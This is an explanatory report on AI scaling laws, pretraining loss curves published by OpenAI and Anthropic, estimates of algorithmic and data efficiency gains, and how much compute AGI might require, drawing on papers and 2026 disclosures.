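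| Compute (FLOP) | Parameters | Tokens | Loss from limited size | Loss from limited text | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 × 10²⁴ | 100 billion | 10 trillion | 0.072 | 0.037 | 1.926 |
| 6 × 10²⁵ | 316 billion | 31.6 trillion | 0.048 | 0.024 | 1.889 |
| 6 × 10²⁶ | 1 trillion | 100 trillion | 0.032 | 0.016 | 1.865 |

The first tenfold increase in compute lowers the loss by 0.036, or about 2%, and the second by only 0.024. Each removes about a third of the loss that remains above the floor E, so each step takes ten times as much compute as the last and achieves less. The probability the model typically gives to the right token (the geometric mean) rises from 14.6% to 15.1% and then to 15.5%. More parameters cannot fully make up for a shortage of text. Even an infinitely large model trained on 10 trillion tokens would have a loss of 1.854.

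Developers have nevertheless kept paying for larger runs. The second *International AI Safety Report* says the compute used in the largest training runs is growing about fivefold a year. At that rate, a tenfold increase takes about 17 months.

### Where the formula came from

In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI showed that loss falls along a smooth curve as model size, text and compute increase. They advised a developer with ten times more compute to make the model about 5.5 times larger but use only 1.8 times more text. Developers followed this advice for two years and trained very large models on comparatively little text.

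Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind corrected the advice in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022). They trained more than 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text, and concluded that model size and the amount of training text should grow in equal proportion. To test this, they trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. This took about as much compute as DeepMind had used for Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla did better on nearly every test. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, scores Chinchilla at 111 and Gopher at 104 on its capability index, with wide margins of error for both.

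The 2022 paper also introduced the formula above, but its constants were slightly wrong. In *Chinchilla Scaling: A replication attempt* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues recovered the data from one of the 2022 paper's charts and found that the published constants fitted them poorly. Their constants, which the example uses, agree better with the advice to increase model size and text together. The example is still a large extrapolation, because it involves hundreds of times more compute than the experiments behind the constants.

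These papers contain the best evidence that compute causes progress, because the researchers varied compute and kept the method much the same. They also show that compute isn't the only cause, since Chinchilla beat Gopher without using much more compute. The constants apply to one way of building models and one collection of text, so a developer with better methods or text would have a different curve.

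### Why lower loss is not the same as greater capability

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) argues that the varied techniques of modern AI mostly harness intelligence that comes from a single process, training a compressor on a very large body of data. A good predictor is also a good compressor, because a computer can store a text in less space if it only has to record where the predictions went wrong. To predict the last line of a proof or the output of a program, a model must have captured something of the mathematics or the code. This makes it plausible that a model with lower loss will usually be more capable.

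But loss is an average over all tokens, and most of them are easy. A model can lower the average by learning more obscure place names without reasoning any better. It can also get much better at the few tokens a proof depends on while the average hardly moves. Small improvements matter a lot in long tasks, where errors accumulate. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time will finish a 100-step task without an error in 37% of attempts. At 99.5%, it will do so in 61%.

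Developers therefore know roughly what loss a training run will reach but not what the model will be able to do. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that nobody on Earth had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between about 0.68 and 0.7 on OpenAI's scale, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). He has reason to expect them, because a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics, but he can't use the formula to predict what they will be.

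A model can have a very high loss and still be very capable. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, imagine a model that never uses the letter Z. It gives a probability of zero to every token that contains it, so its loss is infinite, yet it could still do almost any job. Nobody would build this model by accident, but less obvious changes to the training text or to the way a model splits words into tokens also affect the loss.

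### The loss curves of OpenAI and Anthropic

Frontier developers rarely publish their loss figures, because competitors can tell from them how well pretraining is going. Pachocki published loss figures on 22 November 2026, and Anthropic's chief science officer did the same on 4 December (Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*), both as part of the debate about pacing. Pachocki had proposed that developers agree on limits to loss and not cross them until they can understand and monitor AI well enough.

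OpenAI measured the loss of 13 models on a fixed set of its own code, which it had kept out of their training. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.91 for GPT-4. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on OpenAI's and Anthropic's figures, gives 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November, and 0.732 for an unreleased OpenAI model. METR fitted two straight lines to the points, and Cotra and Denain (2026) report in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast.

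Anthropic's curve has a similar shape. According to 机器之心, loss fell from 0.313 for Claude 1 in March 2023 to 0.279 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, and stayed there for the next two Sonnet models. In 2026 it fell from 0.250 for Mythos Preview in April to 0.237 for Fable 5.2, and an unreleased model reached 0.225 in November. Each company uses its own test text and units, so only the shapes of the curves are comparable, and Anthropic's lower numbers do not mean that its models predict better than OpenAI's.

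Some of OpenAI's sudden improvement may be an artefact. Mowshowitz notes that the company admits its test set is small, and that it changed how its models split text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the curve's shape comes from how OpenAI measured it, though Mowshowitz doubts this. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread, suggests instead that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, and when it fixed the problem in early 2026 it could apply two years of accumulated research and unused computing capacity at once. If so, OpenAI was catching up, and the recent rate of improvement may not last.

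OpenAI and Anthropic both plotted loss against time rather than compute. Raschka would still like to see OpenAI's chart with training FLOP on the horizontal axis. Without it, nobody outside the company can tell how much of the drop in loss came from larger runs, better methods or better-chosen text. Larger runs can't fully explain the drop at Anthropic, since most of the Claude models it released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. The curves do show that pretraining had not reached its limits, though some people had come to believe in 2025 that it had.

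### Models with the same loss and different abilities

Kaplan compared the two sets of figures with scores on a capability index to show what loss does not measure. Such an index combines many benchmarks into one number, and a model scores higher for doing well on harder benchmarks. Epoch AI's index is scaled so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Anthropic has its own version. The table gives scores on both indexes, with the losses and Anthropic's scores as 机器之心 reports them.

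| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's index | Epoch AI's index |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 | 128 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 | 142 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 | 147 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 | 134 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 | 142 |

The three Claude Sonnet models have almost the same loss, but the last scores more than 10 points higher than the first. Among OpenAI's models, o3 scores 22 points higher than GPT-4o on Anthropic's index, with nearly the same loss. GPT-4.5 has a clearly lower loss than o3 but scores 12 points lower, so a limit on loss could have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3. Anthropic had an interest in this conclusion because it was arguing against its competitor's proposal. But Epoch AI's public scores show the same pattern, and its margins of error for o3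 and GPT-4.5 do not overlap.

Loss still matters when the rest of the training is similar. OpenAI trained neither GPT-4o nor GPT-4.5 to reason at length, and GPT-4.5, which has the lower loss, scores about 10 points higher. Some of that gap may be due to better methods, since GPT-4.5 came out nine months later. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) quotes Kaplan's conclusion that loss gives "a lower bound on model capabilities but not an upper bound". In other words, a well-pretrained model will have at least a certain level of ability, but its loss does not show how much more it could gain from further training.

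### Reinforcement learning and inference

Much of the lead of OpenAI's o1 and o3 over GPT-4o comes from reinforcement learning. Most of the compute in this stage goes into the model's attempts at problems, which yield little information for the compute they use. In pretraining, every token provides a correction, whereas an attempt at a hard problem may run to thousands of tokens and produce only a pass or a fail. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, an essay from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, makes this criticism.

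Reinforcement learning was good value at first, because developers had spent so little on it. Epoch AI estimates that, from about September 2024, tripling the compute for training after pretraining was at least as useful as tripling the compute for pretraining. A model trained with the new techniques could match one with roughly ten times more pretraining. In Epoch AI's example, a developer spends about $200 million on pretraining GPT-4.5 and $2 million on later training. With the new techniques, $20 million of pretraining and $2 million of later training would have achieved the same result. Epoch AI adds that the total cost of development may not have fallen, since experiments took more compute.

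Scaling up the training that follows pretraining can't stay cheap indefinitely. Tripling a $2 million budget takes only another $4 million. Once this later training costs as much as pretraining, tripling either one costs the same, and further progress again depends on having far more compute.

Compute can also be used at inference. OpenAI introduced o1 in September 2024 and reported results on the AIME, a difficult mathematics exam for American school students. GPT-4o solved 12% of the problems, and o1 solved 74% with one attempt at each. Its score rose to 83% when OpenAI took the most common of 64 answers, and to 93% when a scoring program chose among 1,000. A 64-fold increase in inference compute thus added 9 percentage points, and a thousandfold increase added 19. As with pretraining, each further gain requires many times more compute than the last.

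Inference compute improves ability on one task at a time, whereas a training run improves every later answer. Producing a token takes about two operations per parameter. If the model with 100 billion parameters writes a million tokens to solve a problem, it uses 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, and its training used as much compute as solving 30 million such problems. A laboratory can therefore devote a very large amount of compute to one famous theorem long before it can offer the same amount to every customer.

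The two uses are hard to separate, because reinforcement learning teaches models to reason at length, which takes more compute at inference. None of this appears in the loss, since OpenAI found, according to overfeed.news, that letting a model write out its reasoning does not reduce its perplexity.

Ivanov estimated how much of recent progress is not explained by lower loss in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*. He studied 19 downloadable reasoning models with 8 billion to a trillion parameters, released between January 2025 and July 2026. He measured the loss of each pretrained model and fitted a formula that predicts the finished model's Epoch score from that loss and its release date. At the same loss, a model released a year later scored 6.9 points higher. The best downloadable models as a group improved by 13.3 points a year, so about half the progress (between 35%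 and 75%) came from something other than lower loss.

Ord had also objected that OpenAI measured loss only on code, and recent models are trained on more code. Ivanov's result hardly changed when he used web pages or other text instead. But the release date in his formula stands for everything that improved over time, including reinforcement learning, longer reasoning and better training data. He is unsure whether the result applies to the leading closed models.

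### The speed-up of 2024

If reinforcement learning and inference opened a new way to turn compute into ability, progress should have sped up when developers began to use them. Epoch AI finds that the best score on its index began to rise about 90% faster in April 2024, and that growth in METR's time horizons sped up by 40% in October 2024. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning training.

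The April date falls before OpenAI released its first reasoning models, in September 2024, but the date of a change in trend is imprecise with so few leading models to fit. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared eight kinds of curve on four measures of ability. On three, the best fit was a separate line for reasoning models, which started higher and rose two to three times faster. The fourth, WeirdML, which allows a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, showed no speed-up. However, it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a change would have been hard to detect.

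Comparing developers strengthens the case that reasoning training caused the speed-up of 2024. nostalgebraist (2024), in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread still active in 2026, points out that this speed-up came from OpenAI's models. Anthropic's models show no such change until late 2025, when their rate of progress also roughly doubled. He suspects that large-scale reinforcement learning caused both speed-ups. Many people instead attribute Anthropic's to AI agents that help with research, and the published scores are not enough to tell which explanation is right. Either way, steady growth in training compute alone does not easily explain two sudden changes at different times.

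The pattern reversed in 2026, when OpenAI's loss began to fall much faster but METR found no comparable change in the capability index. METR has since suggested that models differ in how well they use extra output tokens, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). A model with better pretraining might gain less from reasoning at length, and its advantage would then shrink on benchmarks that allow long answers. METR presents this as a hypothesis in a research note that it reviewed less thoroughly than its usual reports. Until someone tests it, forecasts of capability based on loss alone could be badly wrong in either direction.

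### From capability to AGI

The scaling law best supports the claim that compute affects when AGI arrives. With the same methods and less compute, a developer gets a model that predicts less well and is probably less capable, so any given level of ability comes later. The comparisons between o3 and GPT-4.5 are consistent with this, because they show that a developer can benefit greatly from moving compute from pretraining to other uses, which also need chips.

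The case that AGI needs ever larger pretraining runs is weaker. Larsen and colleagues think it plausible that the pretrained models of late 2026 are already good enough for further training alone to turn one of them into a superhuman AI researcher, which could then build something more capable. They acknowledge that it is unclear to what extent later training depends on better pretraining. If they are right, the next tenfold increase in pretraining compute would be useful but not necessary.

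No value of L corresponds to AGI, so the formula can't show how much compute would be enough. Human performance doesn't supply the missing value, because models beat people at next-token prediction, the task that pretraining optimises, years before they could do a day of skilled work. *Language models are better than humans at next-token prediction* (Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues, 2022) found that even small models of the time predicted ordinary web text better than people did.

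Capability indexes are closer to what people mean by AGI, but no score on them marks AGI either. Epoch AI warns that its evidence for a speed-up comes mostly from mathematics and programming. Programs can check answers in those fields, which is also why reinforcement learning works well there. Under OpenAI's definition, AGI would also have to manage a company or argue a case in court, where a result may take years and depend on much besides the quality of the work. Nobody has measured a scaling law for that kind of work, so the gain in ability from another tenfold increase in compute is unknown.

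## How far better methods and data replace compute

The extent to which better methods and data can make up for a shortage of chips depends on how fast algorithmic efficiency (the A in E = A × C) rises. If it rises quickly, any estimate of the compute that AGI needs will be out of date within a year or two. But estimates of the rate vary enormously, and some past gains seem to have depended on compute growing too.

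### How researchers measure efficiency

Researchers fix a level of ability and ask how much less training compute a developer needs to reach it a year later. Suppose a certain score takes 10²⁶ FLOP today and efficiency improves sixfold a year. The same score would take about 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP after one year (10²⁶ / 6) and about 2.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP after two (10²⁶ / 36).

The sixfold figure is the central estimate of Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They used 1,324 test results to place 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale of ability, on which GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65. Developers have usually adopted better methods and more compute at the same time, so the researchers had to work out what compute does by itself. They assumed that

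ability = k × ln(C) + b

where k is the benefit of more compute and b the quality of the methods and data. To estimate k, they looked at three generations of Meta's Llama models. Each generation contains four models of different sizes that Meta built with the same methods and data, so the differences within it come from compute. The average k was 0.168, which means that ten times more compute adds 0.39 points, a little over a third of the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5.

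Among the best models of their time, b rose by 0.297 points a year. To get the same improvement from compute alone, a developer would need about six times as much (e^(0.297/0.168)). Overall, the best models improved by about 0.55 points a year, so better methods and data account for roughly half of their progress.

A small change in k changes the estimate a lot, because k is in the denominator of an exponent. The Llama 2 models alone give a k of 0.20 and a fourfold yearly gain, while the Llama 3.1 models give 0.12 and a twentyfold gain. Allowing for statistical error, the yearly gain could be anywhere from a factor of 1, which would mean no progress, to a factor of 50. The formula also assumes that better methods help small and large training runs equally. Ho and colleagues did not have enough data to test this assumption, and it may well be wrong.

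### Estimates from threefold to sixtyfold

Ho and a different group of colleagues had found a lower figure in 2024. They studied models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the pretraining compute needed for a given ability fell by a factor of about three each year, according to MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). Their data end before reasoning models, so the figure is now mainly of historical interest.

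MIRI, a nonprofit that works on the dangers of advanced AI, estimated the gain at 16- to 60-fold a year for models from 2023 to 2025. It combined Epoch AI's estimates of training compute with scores from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models. For each level of ability, it drew a line through the models that had reached that level with less compute than any before them. Unlike the 2024 estimate, MIRI's includes gains from training after pretraining.

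One objection is that a few wasteful models produce most of the apparent gain in efficiency. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model and xAI's Grok 3 are widely thought to have made up for mediocre methods with a great deal of compute. A trend line that starts at such a model makes an ordinary successor look like a huge advance in efficiency. However, the trend is also steep at levels of ability where neither model affects the result. Three of those levels show gains of about 16- to 26-fold, so the objection weakens the higher estimates more than the lower ones.

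Both sides may be right, because catching up is easier than leading. Later developers can copy the first one's work and avoid its mistakes. A 60-fold gain would therefore help us estimate how soon a smaller company could reproduce AGI once somebody had built it. But it is a poor guide to how much less compute the first AGI will need, because its developer will have nothing to copy.

Epoch AI surveyed estimates of how fast pretraining becomes more efficient and found that they range, with their margins of error, from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. Companies often keep their training compute secret, so a trend fitted to record-setting models may rest on only a handful of them, and a few such trends give absurd results like 30,000-fold a year. The 2024 estimate assumes that all laboratories are equally efficient at any one time. Parker Whitfill, an economist at MIT, has argued that the true rate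 could be as much as nine times slower once this is corrected.

As a check, Epoch AI compared GPT-3, from 2020, with gpt-oss-20b, a small model that OpenAI released in 2025. The two used about the same training compute, but the newer one does much better on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, which implies a gain of 2- to 5-fold a year. The author's best guess for all stages of training together is about tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2- and 50-fold, though he acknowledges that this estimate is rough.

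| Yearly gain | What the figure describes | FLOP needed after two years for a result that takes 10²⁶ today |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | Pretraining, 2012 to 2023 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ |
| 6-fold | Best models of their time, central estimate from 2025 | 2.8 × 10²⁴ |
| 10-fold | All stages of training, Epoch AI's best guess | 1.0 × 10²⁴ |
| 16-fold | Catching up with an existing level, low end | 3.9 × 10²³ |
| 60-fold | Catching up with an existing level, high end | 2.8 × 10²² |

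After two years, the highest and lowest rows differ by a factor of 400. But even at a threefold improvement a year, the compute needed for the same result falls by about 90% in two years. If a government plans a data centre around the compute that today's best model needed, the same model will probably need only a fraction of it by the time the building opens.

### Improvements that need scale

Efficiency gains this fast are hard to explain by known inventions. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in late 2024, came almost six years after GPT-2. At tenfold a year, efficiency would have improved about a millionfold in that time, yet Epoch AI observes that the two models do not look very different in design.

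Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, looked for the missing gains by training small models with and without the best-known improvements of the period and measuring how much compute each version needed to reach a fixed loss. Most improvements individually saved less than half the compute. The individual gains multiply to 21.7-fold, but a model with all the improvements was only 7.9 times as efficient as one with none. The 2024 estimate had put the total gain between 2012 and 2023 at about 22,000-fold.

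The researchers then varied the size of the models. They compared the Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, with the LSTM, an older design that reads text one token at a time and keeps a running memory. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach an easy loss target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one, so the Transformer's advantage grows with the size of the run.

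This follows from the shape of the scaling law. If loss above the floor falls as C^(−α), and the new design has a larger exponent than the old one, the compute the new design saves is

f(C) = K × C^(1 − α_old/α_new)

where K is a constant. Suppose, for illustration, that the old exponent is 80% of the new one. Then f grows as C^0.2, and every 100,000-fold increase in compute multiplies the advantage by ten, without anybody inventing anything.

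Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated their curves to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for typical leading models of 2023. At that size, the switch to the Transformer makes training 352 times as efficient. Chinchilla's correction, to train smaller models on more text, multiplies efficiency by a further 3.7, and everything else they counted multiplies it by 2.6, for a total gain of about 3,360-fold. The first two improvements, which depend on scale, account for 88% of the total when the factors are compared by their logarithms. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an online essay that draws on their work, treats the Chinchilla correction as the repair of a single mistake, which developers can make only once.

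If this is right, part of what researchers record as better algorithms results from more compute. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with mixture-of-experts models, which activate only part of the network for each token. As training runs grow, the efficiency of these models relative to an LSTM rises about 63% a year, while their efficiency relative to an ordinary Transformer stays at twofold. The yearly rate of algorithmic progress therefore depends on which older model the researcher chooses as a baseline.

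Small developers would then have gained much less than large ones. For a run of 10¹⁶ FLOP, a decade of improvements might have raised efficiency only 20-fold, less than the 32-fold gain from chips that doubled in efficiency every two years. Small developers might also miss the best ideas, because a method that is excellent at 10²⁵ FLOP can be useless in a small test. A limit on compute, whether from a power shortage or regulation, would slow both the discovery and the use of better methods.

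This evidence comes from tiny models, with at most 29 million parameters. Epoch AI calls the extrapolation heroic, because the conclusions apply to runs about 100,000 times larger than the biggest LSTM experiments. A slightly different exponent would change the 352-fold figure considerably. The study also stops in 2023, before developers used reinforcement learning on a large scale. Epoch AI points out that models have since improved during a year when training compute grew little, which is hard to explain by methods whose benefits depend on scale.

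### Whether scale-dependence matters from one year to the next

The dispute matters most for predicting what might happen if AI systems take over AI research. Some researchers expect a "software intelligence explosion", in which AI improves its own methods faster and faster on a fixed stock of chips. In the usual models, the outcome depends on r, the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Progress accelerates if r is high enough and tapers off otherwise. If growing compute has inflated past estimates of efficiency growth, r is lower than those estimates imply and an explosion is less likely.

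Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, accepts the argument but thinks the effect is small. A method that seemed to help only slightly when it was discovered may become very valuable after compute grows a thousandfold, but AI companies probably compare their methods every few months, and compute grows much less in that time. In his invented example, a company trains a model with 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025 and another with 3 × 10²⁵ in 2026. The 2025 methods would have needed 10²⁶ FLOP to match the second model, so the gain appears to be 3.3-fold. To remove the effect of scale, the company should test the 2026 methods at 10²⁵ FLOP. If the old methods would need 2.5 × 10²⁵ to match that result, the gain at constant compute is 2.5-fold, which is smaller but still fast progress.

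Davidson's reasoning is sound within its limits, but nobody outside the companies knows the real numbers, which he asks them to publish. His correction also removes only the compute that arrived within the year. Some of the remaining 2.5-fold gain could come from older ideas that began to help only when runs reached their 2025 size. If compute then stopped growing for several years, developers might run out of such ideas.

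*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) assumes a much closer link, in which investment in compute also drives algorithmic progress. In its model, a slowdown in compute therefore holds back both terms of E = A × C, and an explosion from software alone is impossible. The forecasts rest on this assumption, so they cannot show whether it is true.

### How much of the gain comes from data

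Better training text could also explain efficiency gains that known inventions do not account for. Patel and Han (2026) tested this directly in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose one published recipe for building a model and one public collection of text. They trained models on combinations of the two, such as a 2019 recipe with 2025 text, using up to 10¹⁹ FLOP. Loss is hard to compare between models trained on different text, so they scored each model on ten fairly easy benchmarks instead.

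At 10¹⁹ FLOP, six years of better data reduced the compute needed to reach a given score 12.0-fold, and six years of better model designs reduced it 3.7-fold. The two gains were mostly independent, so a developer with an old design could still benefit from new text. OpenWebText, the 2019 collection, held about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had recommended. Newer collections start from a crawl of the whole web, and their makers train a separate program to pick the pages most likely to improve a model.

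If the two gains multiply, the total is about 44-fold over six years, or slightly less than twofold a year. That is slower than most estimates for large models, as one would expect if some improvements help only at large scale. The comparison is rough because the experiment leaves out reinforcement learning and everything the leading companies keep secret.

The 12-fold figure may not hold at the frontier, where training runs are millions of times larger. A small model has little room for facts, so the choice of training text matters a lot. A large model can absorb far more, and a developer that filters too strictly will run short of text and have to repeat it, which works less well than adding lower-quality text. Patel and Han also think their experiment understates the value of model design. Many design innovations save little compute but keep a huge run from breaking down, and an experiment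 at 10¹⁹ FLOP cannot measure that benefit.

Better data costs money. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data, including practice environments for reinforcement learning. Some data also depends on compute that someone else has already used. In distillation, a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the larger model's ability with 3% of the training compute, but only because Google had already trained the larger model. Synthetic data also depends on earlier compute, because an existing model generates it.

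It is unclear how long data can keep improving. The web is not growing fast enough to supply many more tenfold increases in data, and sorting a fixed stock of pages can only help so much. Patel and Han did not test whether synthetic data can fill the gap. They think AI systems could speed up this kind of research, since much of it is training on one selection of text after another and keeping what works.

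### Anthropic's training runs below 10²⁶ FLOP

Anthropic disclosed on 4 December that most of its 2026 Claude models, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. That figure includes reinforcement learning, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong thread about the disclosure. Some of the models took considerably less than 10²⁶ FLOP. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, said that outsiders generally overestimate how much compute the company uses, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

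The largest training runs elsewhere seem to be much bigger. Our World in Data, using Epoch AI's database, puts OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at about 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the highest estimate for any model. The compute used to train notable models has grown about 4.3-fold a year since 2010. The seven highest estimates are for models from OpenAI, xAI, Meta and Google. However, about half of the notable models have no compute figure, including many of the newest leading ones.

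Kaplan explained the low numbers by rapid algorithmic progress, which he thinks has driven most of the recent growth in model capabilities. 机器之心 reports that he thinks a developer could stay at the frontier in future without a single run above 10²⁶ FLOP, provided that AI keeps making research more productive. Yet he also calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, because a laboratory needs it for experiments and synthetic data. Both claims can be true, because the final training run can shrink while the research that makes this possible uses more and more chips.

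The disclosure is strong evidence against the idea that each advance at the frontier needs a larger training run than the last, but weaker evidence of how much improved methods contributed. 自由時報's *AI變強不必一味堆晶片！Anthropic揭Claude進步關鍵在演算法* (2026), a Taiwanese newspaper report, notes that Anthropic did not publish which new methods each model used or how much each method helped. Anthropic also has one of the world's largest supplies of AI chips, so its results do not show that a small laboratory could do the same.

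"Most" also leaves room for exceptions. In the LessWrong thread, the commenter Vladimir Nesov guesses that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, took more than 10²⁶ FLOP, and that Opus 5.5 probably did too. These are also its strongest models, so the best Claude models may still be the ones that used the most compute. Nesov had earlier guessed that the Opus 4 models took about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, but lowered that estimate after the disclosure.

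Anthropic's motives give little reason to doubt the figures. McCandlish used them to argue that regulators should not rely on the 10²⁶ FLOP threshold that determines which models California's frontier-model law covers. Since June 2026, Anthropic has proposed lowering the threshold for large developers to 10²⁵ FLOP. McCandlish expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because the company believes it trains models more efficiently. He also acknowledged that publishing the figures would help competitors.

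A lower threshold would soon be out of date too. At sixfold a year, efficiency improves tenfold in about 15 months, after which a model that now takes 10²⁶ FLOP would fall below the new limit. backslashN also worries about international agreements that rely on monitoring large data centres. If frontier models take less compute than the agreements' designers assumed, smaller, unmonitored centres could produce dangerous ones. Nesov replies that this depends on how much compute the dangerous abilities take, which could be well above 10²⁶ FLOP for now.

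### How low the requirement could fall

Efficiency can't improve forever, but nobody has derived a theoretical minimum for the compute AGI needs. The usual reference point is the human brain, the only system known to have general intelligence. In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), Joseph Carlsmith collected several ways to estimate the brain's computing power. One starts from its roughly 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, the connections between nerve cells. Each passes on a signal between once every ten seconds and once a second. If a computer needs 1 to 100 FLOP to reproduce the effect of each signal, matching the brain takes 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP per second. Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ would be enough.

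A person of about 32 has lived for 10⁹ seconds. If the brain performs about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, learning up to that age takes about 10²⁴ FLOP, a hundredth of the 10²⁶ FLOP limit that most of the 2026 Claude models stayed under. A thousand of Nvidia's H100 chips, the leading AI chips of 2023, could do this in about 12 days at full speed. Estimates for the brain range from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP per second, so the total could be anywhere between 10²² and 10²⁶ FLOP.

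The brain shows that about 10²⁴ FLOP can be enough with the right methods. This is only a rough minimum, since a machine might manage with less, much as aircraft fly faster than birds. The estimate undermines the claim that AGI needs vastly more training compute than companies already have, but it does not help anyone find the right methods.

The main objection is that evolution shaped the newborn brain's structure, drives and way of learning over hundreds of millions of years, so a fair comparison might have to include some of that evolution. In a 2020 report on such biological estimates, Ajeya Cotra put the total computation of all nervous systems over evolutionary history at about 10⁴¹ FLOP. If AI developers had to repeat all of it, AGI would be out of reach for the foreseeable future.

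That seems far too pessimistic. Evolution searched blindly and mostly for survival and reproduction, while engineers can test ideas deliberately and copy what works. Evolution can also pass on only what fits in the genome, which holds less than a gigabyte of information. A model with 100 billion parameters takes up about 200 gigabytes, so evolution can't have given each child anything like a finished model. It may have supplied a very good learning method, though, and even a method short enough to fit in the genome can still take an enormous search to find.

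AGI would also have to cover nearly all occupations, while a person spends decades becoming good at one or two. Many skills overlap, so learning them all would not take thousands of lifetimes, but it could take more than one. However, children learn to speak from roughly a hundred million words or fewer, while language models are trained on trillions. This gap suggests there is still a lot of room for methods that learn more from less text.

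Cutting compute from 10²⁶ to 10²⁴ FLOP would require a hundredfold gain in efficiency. That would take a little over four years if efficiency rose threefold a year, and about two and a half if it rose sixfold. Both estimates assume that the new methods work as well in small runs as in large ones. If Gundlach and colleagues are right, many of the past gains would be smaller at 10²⁴ FLOP, because scale-dependent improvements help least where compute is scarce.

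## What AI research itself needs: people, experiments and AI agents

Methods that would cut the compute needed for AGI a hundredfold may exist, but someone has to find them. Until recently, this took skilled people and chips for their experiments. AI agents now do a growing part of the work. If they could do all of it, a company could buy research as it buys chips, and research would no longer be a separate item on the usual list of conditions for AGI.

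### From an idea to a better model

Research begins with an idea, for example a new rule for adjusting a model's parameters during training. A researcher writes the code, trains one small model with the new rule and another with the old one, and compares them. Most ideas fail at this point. Researchers test the rest on larger models, because a method that helps a small model can be useless in a large one. A few end up in the training run of a new product.

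Suppose a laboratory tests 1,000 ideas at 10²⁰ FLOP each, then retests 30 of them at 10²² FLOP each and 3 of those at 10²⁴ FLOP each. The small tests use 10²³ FLOP in total, the medium ones 3 × 10²³ and the large ones 3 × 10²⁴. Almost 90% of the compute therefore goes to the large tests of three ideas that have already passed two rounds.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* divides the human side of this work into engineering and research. Engineers write code, set up the machines and monitor training runs. Researchers choose experiments, interpret the results and decide what to try next. AI agents can take over tasks of both kinds, but they also use compute, so a laboratory has to divide its supply between running agents and running experiments.

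### How far labour and compute replace each other

A simple formula for this process comes from Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, which works on AI safety. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses it in this form:

S = k × L^0.55 × R^0.45

S is the speed of software progress, or how fast better methods arrive. L is research labour by people or AI, R is research compute, and k is a constant. Increasing compute alone tenfold multiplies S by 10^0.45, or about 2.8, while doing the same with labour alone multiplies it by 10^0.55, or about 3.5. Because the exponents add up to one, increasing both tenfold multiplies S by ten.

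In this formula, a laboratory can always make up for a shortage of one input with more of the other, though at a worsening rate. To double its progress without adding labour, it needs about 4.7 times the research compute.

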